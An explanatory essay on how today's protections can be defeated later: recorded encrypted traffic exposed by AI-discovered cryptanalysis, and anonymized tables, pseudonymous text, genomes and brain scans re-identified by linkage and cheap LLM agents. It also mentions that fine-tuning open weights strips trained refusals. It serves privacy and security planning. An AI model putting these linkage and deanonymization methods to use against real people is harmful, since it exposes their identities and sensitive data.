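# Protections deployed today that future AI capabilities will retroactively defeat

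## How a protection can fail after the fact

Retroactive defeat means breaking a protection on copies made while the protection still held. The idea comes from cryptography. An eavesdropper who records encrypted traffic today cannot read it, but storage is cheap, so the eavesdropper can keep the recording until someone finds a better method of attack, and read it then. Cryptographers call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later". It was already a leading concern of security agencies in September 2026, according to *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026).

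The same reasoning applies outside encryption. A hospital that publishes patient records without names, or a court that posts a filing with passages blacked out, also relies on a task being too hard for attackers and cannot recall the copies it releases. Encryption comes first because its failure is the easiest to follow step by step.

### The recorded message

Two computers that open a secure connection usually begin by agreeing on a secret key over a line that others may be tapping. In the elliptic-curve method, one of the most widely used, both computers know a public starting point G on a curve. One picks a secret number a and sends the point A = aG, meaning G added to itself a times under the curve's addition rule. The other picks a secret number b and sends B = bG. The first computes aB and the second computes bA. Both get the same point, abG, and use it to derive the key that encrypts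 everything they send afterwards.

The eavesdropper's recording contains A, B and the encrypted messages, and G is public, so anyone who can work out a from A can compute aB, derive the key and read the conversation. Nobody has published a way to work out a on an ordinary computer in a realistic time. In 1994, though, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer (a machine that uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster) could do it. No such machine exists yet. Well-designed systems delete a and b when the conversation ends, so a thief who steals the computer a year later won't find them. Deletion doesn't prevent the quantum attack, because the attacker can recalculate a from the recording.

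The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, a family of methods based on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, even quantum computers cannot solve quickly. A messaging service that switches to these methods protects every message sent from then on, but not the messages someone has already recorded. Those recordings still contain the old key exchange, and a software update cannot change a file on someone else's disk. When the US National Security Agency warned about quantum computers in 2023, it therefore singled out information "with long-term secrecy requirements". A diplomatic cable or a medical history may still do damage decades later, unlike a stolen password that its owner has since changed.

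### The disclosures of December 2026

Governments and companies had spent years preparing for a quantum computer. The warning that came in December 2026 had a different origin.

On 2 December the NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, the most sensitive US networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its reasons, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), were that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, and that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to read once they have the means. The agency advised operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, deal with equipment they cannot patch, and move their connections to a current protocol with approved settings (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant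 encryption*). It added that some equipment agencies buy today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned, but they still asked industry to upgrade quickly. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, issued their own call to migrate as soon as possible.

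Otto's report presented the NSA's advice as a response to research on lattice problems that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published on 30 November. These problems concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, and two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on them. The research weakened the mathematics behind both standards in theory but broke neither in practice. British officials corrected the report on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery behind the advice was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work, because it concerned algorithms already in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether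 the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and thought it would remain "the domain of national security".

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the US government. The companies wrote that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards, posed no immediate threat to the public, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies moved up their own migration, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

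The companies restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact timeline of discovery. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards, or disclosed whether the weaknesses only weaken the assumptions behind them or break them outright. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, inferred from what the agencies left out that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA, an older method, might serve for a while longer. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, was more cautious about RSA and advised organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk.

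The missing detail matters especially for stored traffic. Public-key methods let strangers agree on a key, as in the example above, and let people sign messages so that others can check who sent them. A weakness in key agreement exposes recorded traffic. A weakness in a signature method is also serious, because it lets an attacker forge new messages, but it does not expose old recordings. So the December disclosures do not establish that anyone can read, or soon will be able to read, what eavesdroppers have already stored. The official reassurance does not rule this out either, since "no immediate threat" describes what attackers can do now, and people who harvest traffic are prepared to wait. Whitehouse's phrase about national security is not much comfort, because intelligence services are the most likely to have kept the recordings.

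### Old weaknesses and a new way of finding them

According to the joint statement, the weaknesses "have always existed". They are mathematical, so the ciphers were as weak on the day engineers first installed them as they are now, and every message ever sent under them carries the same flaw. The ciphers did not change in 2026, but somebody learned more about them. A safeguard can therefore have a good record only because nobody has yet found its flaw.

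An earlier result shows that the knowledge needed for a new attack can be ordinary. Anthropic's models had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. It ran in a few hours against a deliberately weakened version that HAWK's designers had offered as a challenge. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* describes the attack and calls it worrying that it contains no fundamentally new mathematics and only extends tools that were "lying around and well-known". Any specialist could have combined them, but as far as the public knows, none had. According to L’Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*, Anthropic had also announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model found theoretical vulnerabilities in two algorithms, neither of which endangers systems in use.

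Anthropic and OpenAI defend this kind of testing by pointing out that ciphers earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. This is the best method cryptographers have, but a cipher's record is only as good as the attacks it has survived. Twenty years of failed attacks by human specialists is strong evidence that such specialists can't break a cipher, but weaker evidence that a model can't, because a model can try far more combinations of known tools than they had time for. The same doubt applies to the replacements. After its lattice papers, Anthropic described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two new standards over the long run. The NSA has nevertheless announced no plan to drop ML-KEM.

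Ma (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the flaws "were discovered by AI, not quantum computers", but officials have not disclosed whether an attacker needs a quantum computer to exploit them. Valsorda argues that the attack must run on ordinary machines, because a purely quantum method would not be a significant threat without a leap in quantum hardware that nobody has mentioned.

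This changes what planners have to watch. A quantum computer is a large physical object, so organizations could follow its progress and set deadlines accordingly. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set its own for 2029. Some organizations treated such deadlines as optional because the machine might never be built. On 3 December, Whitehouse told them that this was no longer a defence. A mathematical insight comes with much less warning. It can emerge from a test of an unreleased model, and the public may learn of it months later, or not at all if a less cooperative laboratory finds it first. Prince suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum".

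Early warning helps with whatever people can still change. Tsai quotes a report that, hours after the NSA's advice, four bitcoin wallets idle since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoin to newer, safer address formats. Whoever holds a coin's keys can move it, but a sender can't do anything similar for a message that has already been recorded.

### From ciphers to other safeguards

Encryption is a relatively favourable case. Specialists attack ciphers in public for years before anyone relies on them, standards bodies prepare successors, and governments set dates for the change. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. The safeguards on published datasets and redacted files rarely get comparable testing or planning. These files are also easier for attackers to collect. An eavesdropper has to tap a line, but anyone can download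 a public file, and publishers often encourage people to do so.

A release here means making an object available in a form that others can copy and keep. Putting a file on a public website is a release even if the owner soon deletes it, because someone may have already saved it. Letting approved visitors read the same file on a supervised computer, with no way to take a copy, is not a release. After a release, the owner can improve the protection only on new copies. The general form of the eavesdropper's strategy, "harvest now, exploit later", is to collect protected material today in order to break its protection later with better tools.

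The usual harm with personal information is re-identification, which means linking a record or text to the person it concerns after the names have been removed. Attackers do this by combining the released data with outside information, called auxiliary data. Suppose a hospital publishes a nameless record of a 52-year-old cyclist admitted on a certain date with a broken hip. A local newspaper report of the accident that names the cyclist is auxiliary data. The hospital does not control the newspaper and cannot know what other sources will appear online in the next ten years, so the attack can become easier even if nobody's tools improve.

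But the tools are improving. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions, write, and draw inferences from documents. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser. A person gives it a goal, and it repeatedly takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step. Much privacy has depended on the fact that finding the newspaper report would take an investigator an afternoon, and few records justify that much work. An agent can do the same searching for thousands of records while its operator does something else.

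People also release AI models. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how they use it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else can use it to remove those refusals.

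Several protections in common use share the cipher's exposure to later attackers:

- Anonymized datasets leave out names and blur or drop other details, in the hope that nobody can match a row to a person.
- Interviews, posts and other free texts appear under a pseudonym or with the names removed, and depend on readers failing to recognize the author from the style or the story.
- Redacted documents hide some passages and depend on the rest of the page not giving those passages away.
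- Watermarks are hidden signals in a picture, recording or text that mark where it came from.
- Protective noise is a set of tiny changes to an image that are meant to stop AI models from learning an artist's style or a person's face.
- CAPTCHAs are the small puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, and they make a useful contrast, because a site can replace a beaten puzzle the same day.
- Safeguards in published model weights, such as trained refusals or gaps in the training data, depend on nobody being able to remove or fill them cheaply.

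Some protections do not belong on such a list. Differential privacy, for example, puts a mathematical limit on what an output can reveal about any person, however capable the attacker.

Someone about to release one of these objects will normally test whether today's attackers can break its protection. They also have to judge whether disclosure would still harm anyone once breaking the protection becomes practical. This means comparing how long the content will stay sensitive with how long the protection will last, which cryptographers do with a rule called Mosca's inequality. A sealed bid may stop being sensitive once the contract is signed, but a person's genome stays sensitive for life, and some of what it reveals is about their children. Protection that is ample for the bid could therefore be far too short-lived for the genome, and the releaser has to make this judgement before the first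 copy goes out.

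## Sorting protections by how they fail

Asking how long the content will stay sensitive is one part of a test with three questions:

1. Can an attacker keep a copy of the protected object?
2. Can the defender change the protection on copies that are already out?
3. Will the content still matter when the protection breaks?

Retroactive defeat is a danger only when the attacker has an old copy to go back to, the defender cannot repair the protection, and the break comes soon enough to hurt someone.

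Anyone can copy a public file, so the only doubt is whether an attacker can copy material that passes between private parties. Even there, storage is not a real obstacle. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) puts the cost of keeping 1% of the world's internet traffic on a commercial cloud service at around $1 billion a year, and tape would be cheaper. Two computers often agree on an encryption method before encryption starts, so an eavesdropper can see which conversations use post-quantum methods and keep only the others. The estimate leaves out the cost of getting access to the cables, which is a serious obstacle. But collecting takes no skill in code-breaking, as *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) points out, so the collector can wait for somebody else to invent the attack.

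The protection on a photograph can't be replaced once someone else has collected the photograph. Fawkes and LowKey are programs that add protective noise to a picture before its owner posts it, so that a facial recognition model trained on the picture will fail to recognize the person elsewhere. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that no such program can work for long, because the user has to protect the picture before the company that collects it chooses a training method. The company can retrain whenever a better method appears, even if it doesn't know that Fawkes exists. If the makers of Fawkes release a stronger version, the company can ignore the new pictures and train on the old ones, since a model that has learned a face at 20 can still recognize it at 30. The paper therefore rejects the usual description of an "arms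 race", in which each side answers the other's last move.

It is harder to judge whether the content will still matter. Some content, like the sealed bid, soon stops being sensitive. For such content, *Securing Cryptography* must be wrong to tie the damage from a late break to the data's original sensitivity, regardless of its relevance by then. Other content can become more revealing with age. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes a study that decoded more than fifty classes of mental process from brain-scan maps that other researchers had contributed to the NeuroVault archive for unrelated purposes. Those who shared the maps could not have listed what the maps would later reveal. Anyone releasing a file therefore has to consider what more capable methods might extract from it, as well as what people can see in it now.

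### What a protection rests on

If the three answers suggest danger, the next question is what keeps the attacker out today. The information may be absent, as when an editor has deleted a paragraph and the file contains nothing to recover. Recovery may require a hard computation, as with the recorded key exchange, which determines the secret key. Or recovery may take too much human effort, like the search for the newspaper report about the injured cyclist, which requires only patience and ordinary skill.

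Protections that look similar can work in different ways. Fawkes leaves the face in a photo recognizable to friends. Other tools erase the face or replace it with a synthetic one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude these tools from their argument because they aim to prevent even humans from recognizing the person.

### Practical obscurity

The legal term for protection by effort is practical obscurity, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI kept criminal histories, or "rap sheets", on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press group asked for only the public-record entries on the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family company a state commission had linked to organized crime. They argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose because those events had already been public.

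The Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". It added that computers store information that people would otherwise have forgotten, as the FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80. It held that a private citizen's interest in the "practical obscurity" of a rap sheet, a phrase it took from the government, outweighs the public's interest in seeing it.

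The ruling withheld the FBI's compilation from the people who had requested it but left the courthouse records open to anyone with enough time to search them. Medico's protection would therefore last only until someone could easily compile their own summary.

Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) applied the idea to the internet in *The Case for Online Obscurity*. They call information obscure if search engines don't list it, a password or privacy setting blocks it, it doesn't identify the person, or its meaning is unclear to outsiders. A post under a false name meets the third condition, and a joke that only friends can follow meets the fourth. They also describe a New Jersey case in which a company wanted a county's land records in bulk for a searchable database. The records contained social security numbers, which visitors to the county clerk's office could already read, but the state's supreme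 court ordered the county to redact them. In *The Great Scrape*, an article on the mass copying of data from websites, Solove and Hartzog (2025) cite the 1989 ruling.

According to a 2013 essay from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, obscurity deters less committed people by requiring effort, though determined people with the right tools can always get through. Hartzog and Stutzman cite several scholars who wrote between 2002 and 2010 that the internet, or search engines, had already destroyed obscurity. Those scholars had a good case for records that carry a name, since anyone can type a name into a search box. Anonymous text stayed protected for longer because identifying its author took either data in neat tables or a skilled investigator.

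In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested practical obscurity, the assumption that unmasking pseudonymous users is possible in theory but too costly to do broadly, and concluded that it no longer holds. Some of their test accounts belonged to people who had openly linked them to their real names, and who may have been less careful than someone in hiding. Others were made by splitting a single Reddit user's history into two parts, which are more alike than two separate accounts would be. Both choices make matching easier, so the share of people they identified may be too high for the average user. These choices cast less doubt on the finding that each attempt costs little.

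### What stronger AI changes

Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each attempt to identify the person behind a profile. Their agent used clues that a skilled investigator would also have noticed, so it only had to be cheaper than one. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator spends three hours on a profile and charges $50 an hour. Investigating ten thousand profiles would then cost $1.5 million by hand and at most $40,000 with the agent. Few people have an enemy who would pay $150 to identify them, but a fraudster working through a list might well pay $4. Protections that rely on attacks taking too much effort will therefore fail first, since a model only has to match what people can already do.

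Cheaper computing hardly weakens a good cipher. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values. If every guess became a million times cheaper, trying them all would still cost as much as about 2<sup>108</sup> guesses do today, which nobody could afford. The attacker needs a new method, and some ciphers are more vulnerable to one than others. Public-key systems depend on problems with a great deal of mathematical structure, which Shor's algorithm exploits. The ciphers that encrypt the message itself, once two computers share a key, are more robust. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* (Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues, 2026) states that no known quantum algorithm breaks them, and cites a proof that a quantum computer can speed up plain guessing only to a limited degree. But nobody has proved that no attack is better than guessing, and a strong message cipher doesn't help if the attacker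 can derive the key from the recorded exchange. Stronger AI may find such a method for some of these systems, as it apparently did in 2026, but nobody can say in advance which ones.

Other protections rely on hard computations that researchers have not spent decades analyzing. Protective noise works because current models misread it, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see no reason to expect that future models will too. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* cites similar findings that newer machine learning methods can link supposedly anonymized chest X-rays and heart traces back to patients. With no cipher protecting them, these files were safe because nobody yet knew how to identify patients from them. For planning purposes, that protection is closer to obscurity than to encryption.

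Absent information is different, because no amount of intelligence can recover it. If an editor deletes a name, and everything else the attacker can learn fits a thousand people equally well, the best possible guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. But context can narrow the candidates. If the remaining text mentions a transfer from the Leeds office in March and a period of parental leave, perhaps only two people fit, and a guess is right half the time. The U.S. Supreme Court made the same point in 1989 about disciplinary summaries from the Air Force Academy, whose subjects readers could often recognize from the details left in them after the names were deleted. Stronger models are better at this narrowing, and new auxiliary data gives them more to work with. Deletion therefore protects people only to the extent that the attacker can't find the same information elsewhere. A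 wrong guess can also harm the person the model names.

### The test applied

The table below sorts eight common protections, and its last column shows what is lost when each one fails. Losing secrecy means that somebody learns something. Losing evidence means that people can no longer rely on a mark to show where an object came from. Losing control over use means that somebody can do what the protection was meant to prevent. The table has no column for whether the content will still matter, because the same cipher can protect a lunch order or a diagnosis.

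| Protection | Can an attacker keep a copy? | Can the defender replace it on old copies? | What it rests on | What is lost when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted traffic | Yes, with access to the line | No | Hard computation | Secrecy |
| Anonymized tables | Yes | No | Absence of names; effort of matching the other details | Secrecy |
| Pseudonymous text | Yes | No | Effort | Secrecy |
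| Redacted documents | Yes | No | Absence, if the text is really gone; effort of inferring it from context | Secrecy |
| Protective noise | Yes | No | Computation that current models do badly | Control over use |
| Watermarks | Yes | No | Difficulty of finding, removing or forging the signal | Evidence |
| CAPTCHAs | Yes, but an old puzzle is of little use | Yes, the site sets a new puzzle | A task that programs do badly or at too high a cost | Control over use |
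| Open weights | Yes | No | Effort and cost of retraining; absence of material left out of training | Control over use |

Several rows list two things the protection rests on, and the protection usually lasts only as long as the weaker one. For example, a hospital can permanently delete the names from a dataset, but if birth dates and postcodes remain, the patients' privacy depends on nobody making the effort to match them to named records.

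### If everything fails eventually

Some protections, when they fail, also expose what they protected in the past. An attacker who has kept a copy of an encrypted message can read it once the encryption can be broken, even if the sender has since switched to a stronger method. By contrast, when burglars learn to pick a certain lock, the houses that use it are at risk from that day until the owners change their locks, but nobody can go back and burgle a house as it stood ten years ago. It would be useful to separate these two kinds of failure even if every protection eventually failed. Not all of them do, since deleted information that exists nowhere else stays deleted.

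*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, makes this distinction within cryptography. Encrypted data has to withstand later attacks as well, but a login only has to be secure when it takes place. An organization can therefore keep an old login method until a working attack exists and then switch it off. Waiting too long could expose new logins to attack, but it wouldn't compromise past ones.

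A recorded encrypted conversation can be safe from one failure and exposed to another. Moody and colleagues describe forward secrecy, a property of connections that use a fresh key for each conversation and a separate long-term key to prove identity. A thief who steals the long-term key cannot read earlier conversations, but a break in the mathematics of the key exchange still exposes them all. Engineers can thus protect earlier messages from some later failures if they plan for it before sending the first one.

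Most digital signatures need to hold only for moments, but Banerjee and colleagues note that some must hold for decades, such as those on legal documents or on the built-in software of long-lived machines. If forgery became possible in 2035, a contract from 2026 would become doubtful evidence, because a court could not tell from the signature alone whether it was made in 2026 or forged later. The people who hold the contract want it to stay valid, so they have a reason to sign it again with a stronger method while the old signature still counts. Encrypted files that have already been stolen, such as medical records, can't be protected this way because the thief has no reason to re-encrypt them.

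A replaceable protection can also guard something whose exposure can't be undone. Suppose a CAPTCHA keeps programs out of an archive of court filings, and it fails for one weekend. The site can install a better puzzle on Monday, but by then a program may have copied the whole archive. The site would then have released the filings without deciding to, and the three questions would apply to them.

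## Testing an anonymized dataset

Most anonymized tables keep columns such as birth date, sex and postcode. None of these identifies anyone alone, but several together often do, so privacy researchers call them quasi-identifiers. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) recounts the best-known case. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released insurance claims for 135,000 patients without their names and addresses. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20. It gave each voter's name, birth date, sex and postcode, and the claims also included the last three. She matched the two files and found the medical record of the state's governor, William Weld. Joining a nameless record to a named one through the columns they share is called linkage.

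### The arithmetic of uniqueness

Linkage works best when a person's combination of attributes is unique. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) calculated that two sexes, five postcodes, and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years give 365,000 possible combinations for Cambridge. The city had only 54,805 voters, so most of them probably had a unique combination.

The same reasoning gives a quick estimate for other places. Suppose 8,000 people live in a postcode and their ages are evenly spread over 80 years. There are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. Each neighbour has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing a given resident's combination, so the chance that none of the 7,999 neighbours shares it is (1 − 1/58,400)<sup>7,999</sup>, which is about e<sup>−8,000/58,400</sup>, or 87%.

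Sweeney's estimate of the share of Americans who were unique, from the 1990 census, was also 87%, or 216 million of 248 million people, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. The agreement is partly luck, because real postcodes vary in size. For a postcode with 30,000 residents, the formula gives 60%. Using the 2000 census, Golle got 63% in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*. Sweeney's figure falls to 53% if the table gives the town instead of the postcode, and to 18% if it gives only the county.

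Small changes to the columns make a large difference. The table below keeps the illustrative postcode of 8,000 people.

| Columns released with the postcode | Possible combinations | Average residents per combination | Chance that a resident is unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth, sex | 160 | 50 | Practically zero |
| Month and year of birth, sex | 1,920 | 4.2 | 1.6% |
| Full birth date, sex | 58,400 | 0.14 | 87% |
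| Full birth date, sex, and an attribute with five equally common values | 292,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. In a 5-anonymous table, an attacker who knows a patient's quasi-identifiers finds at least five matching rows and can't tell which is the patient's. Publishers usually achieve this by making columns coarser, for example by replacing birth dates with birth years, and by deleting the rows that still match fewer than k − 1 others.

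*Anonymization* (Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues, 2024) explains why this often fails. The publisher has to guess which columns an attacker might know, and one wrong guess can undo the protection. If all five matching patients have the same diagnosis, the attacker learns it without knowing which row belongs to the target. Combining two releases can also expose a patient. Suppose a hospital publishes the same patients' records twice, grouped differently each time. A woman's group in the first release contains cases of asthma, diabetes and epilepsy, and her group in the second contains epilepsy, migraine and gout. Neither release reveals her diagnosis on its own, but an attacker who has both can work out that she has epilepsy, because it is the only diagnosis in both groups.

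### Tables in which any column can identify

A tester can list the quasi-identifiers in a short medical table, but a record of someone's purchases, films or movements may have hundreds of entries, and an acquaintance could know any of them.

In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names but kept the ratings and their dates. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) presents a program that compares a few facts about a person with every record. The program gives more weight to films that few people have rated, because they narrow the search far more. It reports a match only if the best record scores well above the second best.

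Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the program with facts drawn from the records. Eight ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks were enough to single out 99% of subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. These figures apply to an attacker who already has the facts. To see whether such facts were publicly available, they compared the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb with the records and found strong matches for two of them. Nobody confirmed these matches, and the sample was too small to estimate how many subscribers were exposed. But one matched record included films that hinted at the user's politics and religion, and the user's public ratings contained no such hints.

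Netflix had assured customers that they probably couldn't reliably identify even their own ratings, because it had published less than a tenth of its data. Many publishers similarly argue that if a table covers only a sample of the population, the one row that matches a person might belong to someone else with the same attributes.

*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) tested this defence. Its statistical model learns from a sample how common each attribute is and which attributes go together, then estimates how likely a person is to be unique in the full population. When trained on 1% samples of US census data, the model was wrong about only 5% of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique. An attacker can therefore often tell which matches to trust.

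Rocher and colleagues also distinguish being unique from being correctly matched, since a guess can be right even when several people fit the data. They estimate that Weld had a 58% chance of being unique by birth date, sex and postcode, but that Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being right. With 15 demographic attributes, they estimate that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. The paper's abstract extends this figure to all Americans. The figure describes the risk from an attacker who knows all 15 attributes of a named person, which would be hard for a stranger to learn but easier for a company that trades in personal data.

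Even fewer facts can identify someone in location records. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of mobile phone data on 1.5 million people. The data gave only the hour and the nearest antenna, but four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people. A colleague who knows where someone lives and works, and where they went on two particular evenings, may already have four points.

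### What gets worse after release

A column can be harmless when a table is released and become a quasi-identifier later, as more outside information becomes available. Rocher and colleagues calculate that if Weld's medical record had also given his number of children, the match would have had a 99.8% chance of being right instead of 77%. To use that column, an attacker would have needed more than a voter list, such as a family history found online ten years later. Companies collect such facts in bulk. The data broker Acxiom claims to have about 1,500 pieces of information on each consumer, according to Gadotti and colleagues.

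Some outside information becomes outdated, for example when people move. El Emam and colleagues warn that matching files from different periods can produce false matches. These errors offer limited protection, because an attacker who keeps an old hospital table can just as easily keep a voter list from the same period.

Matching methods have improved too. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the Netflix data. Each agent received a pool of 1,000 subscribers and a few facts about one of them, with the dates shifted by up to three weeks and about half of the ratings changed by one star. With two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for the 2008 method. An agent running Claude 4.5 found it 53% of the time, and its results varied widely. With eight ratings, all the methods succeeded at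 least 97% of the time.

Finding someone among 1,000 people is easier than among 480,189, so these rates don't apply to the full release. Not every agent beat the old program, but specialists created that program, while the agents needed only general instructions in plain English. Ko and colleagues also had an agent search the web for the people behind 40 sets of search queries that AOL released in 2006, and it identified ten of them. Agents can also identify people from other free text. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026), for example, linked interviews with scientists to published research.

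In their 2019 retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov concluded that "attacks only get better with time" and that designers often underestimate auxiliary data. They want the data holder, rather than critics, to bear the burden of proof by showing that nobody can link the data to individuals. This standard is hard to meet for a table of individual records because the publisher would have to rule out sources that don't exist yet, but it does at least place the burden on the only party that can still prevent the release.

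A successful match also has lasting effects. If someone links a subscriber's Netflix record to her name, she can't safely discuss the same films under a new pseudonym, because the record would connect it to her.

### Genomes and head scans

Unlike an address, a person's genome can't be changed. *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference* (Gymrek et al., 2013) showed that an unnamed man's Y chromosome can suggest his surname, because fathers often pass both to their sons and amateur genealogists post both online. His age and region can narrow the search further. *Identity Inference of Genomic Data Using Long-Range Familial Searches* (Erlich et al., 2018) examined a broader method, in which the attacker looks for the person's distant cousins in a genealogy database and works through the family tree from there. Someone who never took a DNA test can become identifiable because a third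 cousin took one, perhaps years after a research project published that person's genome.

Matching genomes to face photographs has worked less well. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* (2021) reports a test that predicted visible traits from photographs and looked for genomes that fit. Few of the top matches were correct, and the success rate stayed fairly low even when the researchers supplied the true traits. Better image recognition alone would therefore not make this attack effective, and attackers would have to use more traits.

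Ordinary linkage can also re-identify genomic records. Sweeney's group named people from their profiles in the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share their genomes publicly, by matching birth dates, postcodes and similar details with voter lists and other sources. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* reports that 84 to 97% of the names were correct. That figure is the attack's precision, the share of its guesses that are right. An attack can have high precision but low recall, which is the share of all targets that it correctly identifies. For example, an attack that names ten people out of a thousand and gets nine right has a precision of 90% and a recall of 0.9%.

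Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain usually captures the face as well, and software can rebuild it. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 182 people in which free software matched up to 59% of the rebuilt faces to the right photograph, and commercial software matched 92 to 98%. Every scan had a matching photograph in the pool, which a real attacker could not count on. The paper also cites a study of scans from which researchers had removed the face. The success rate was 9.6% with 157 candidates, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. Removing the face helps, but these rates are still 15, 52 and about 260 times the rate from random guessing, so the scans keep some identifying information. An attacker who knows which town or clinic the volunteers came from can also shrink the pool of candidates.

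Pernet and colleagues wanted to show which brain data researchers can still share. They asked imaging experts to rate 34 types of data on how likely someone is to attach a name to the data and how well the data distinguish one person from another. The experts classed one type, unaltered structural scans, as identifiable. They classed 20 as distinctive, which means that the data can single out a person but offer no obvious way to find their name. They put the other 13 in the low-likelihood class. Those 13 make up 38% of the list, or 67% with ten borderline types included. The panel thinks researchers can share these types with minimal restrictions.

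The reasoning behind the ratings is sound for now. A pattern of brain connections can show that the same person took part in two studies, but it leads to a name only if some database lists such patterns beside names, and as of 2026 hardly any public database does. That could change if clinics or makers of consumer headsets began to build such databases. The panel says that its ratings are not fixed properties of the data and may need periodic revision. The ratings also don't cover people with visible abnormalities, or the ages and clinical details that usually accompany a scan.

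Some of the panel's advice will stay useful longer than the ratings. The panel recommends removing the face instead of blurring it, because software might reverse the blur. It also warns that software can sometimes reconstruct a removed face, using the rest of the head to infer its shape.

### The case for de-identification

El Emam and colleagues collected the actual attacks published up to October 2010 to check whether every anonymized table is as easy to break as stories like Weld's may suggest. They found 14 attacks, which had re-identified 26% of records on average, or 34% for health data. Because the studies were few and very different, the true average for all data could plausibly lie between 5 and 48%.

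More importantly, 12 of the 14 attacks were on data that didn't meet existing standards. One such standard, the Safe Harbor rule in US health privacy law, requires publishers to remove 18 kinds of identifier. They can keep only the year of a date and the first three digits of a postcode, or no digits if the area those three cover has 20,000 people or fewer. The governor's record wouldn't have met this standard because it included a full birth date and postcode. Only one attack was on health data that met a standard. The US health department commissioned that attack, which correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013%.

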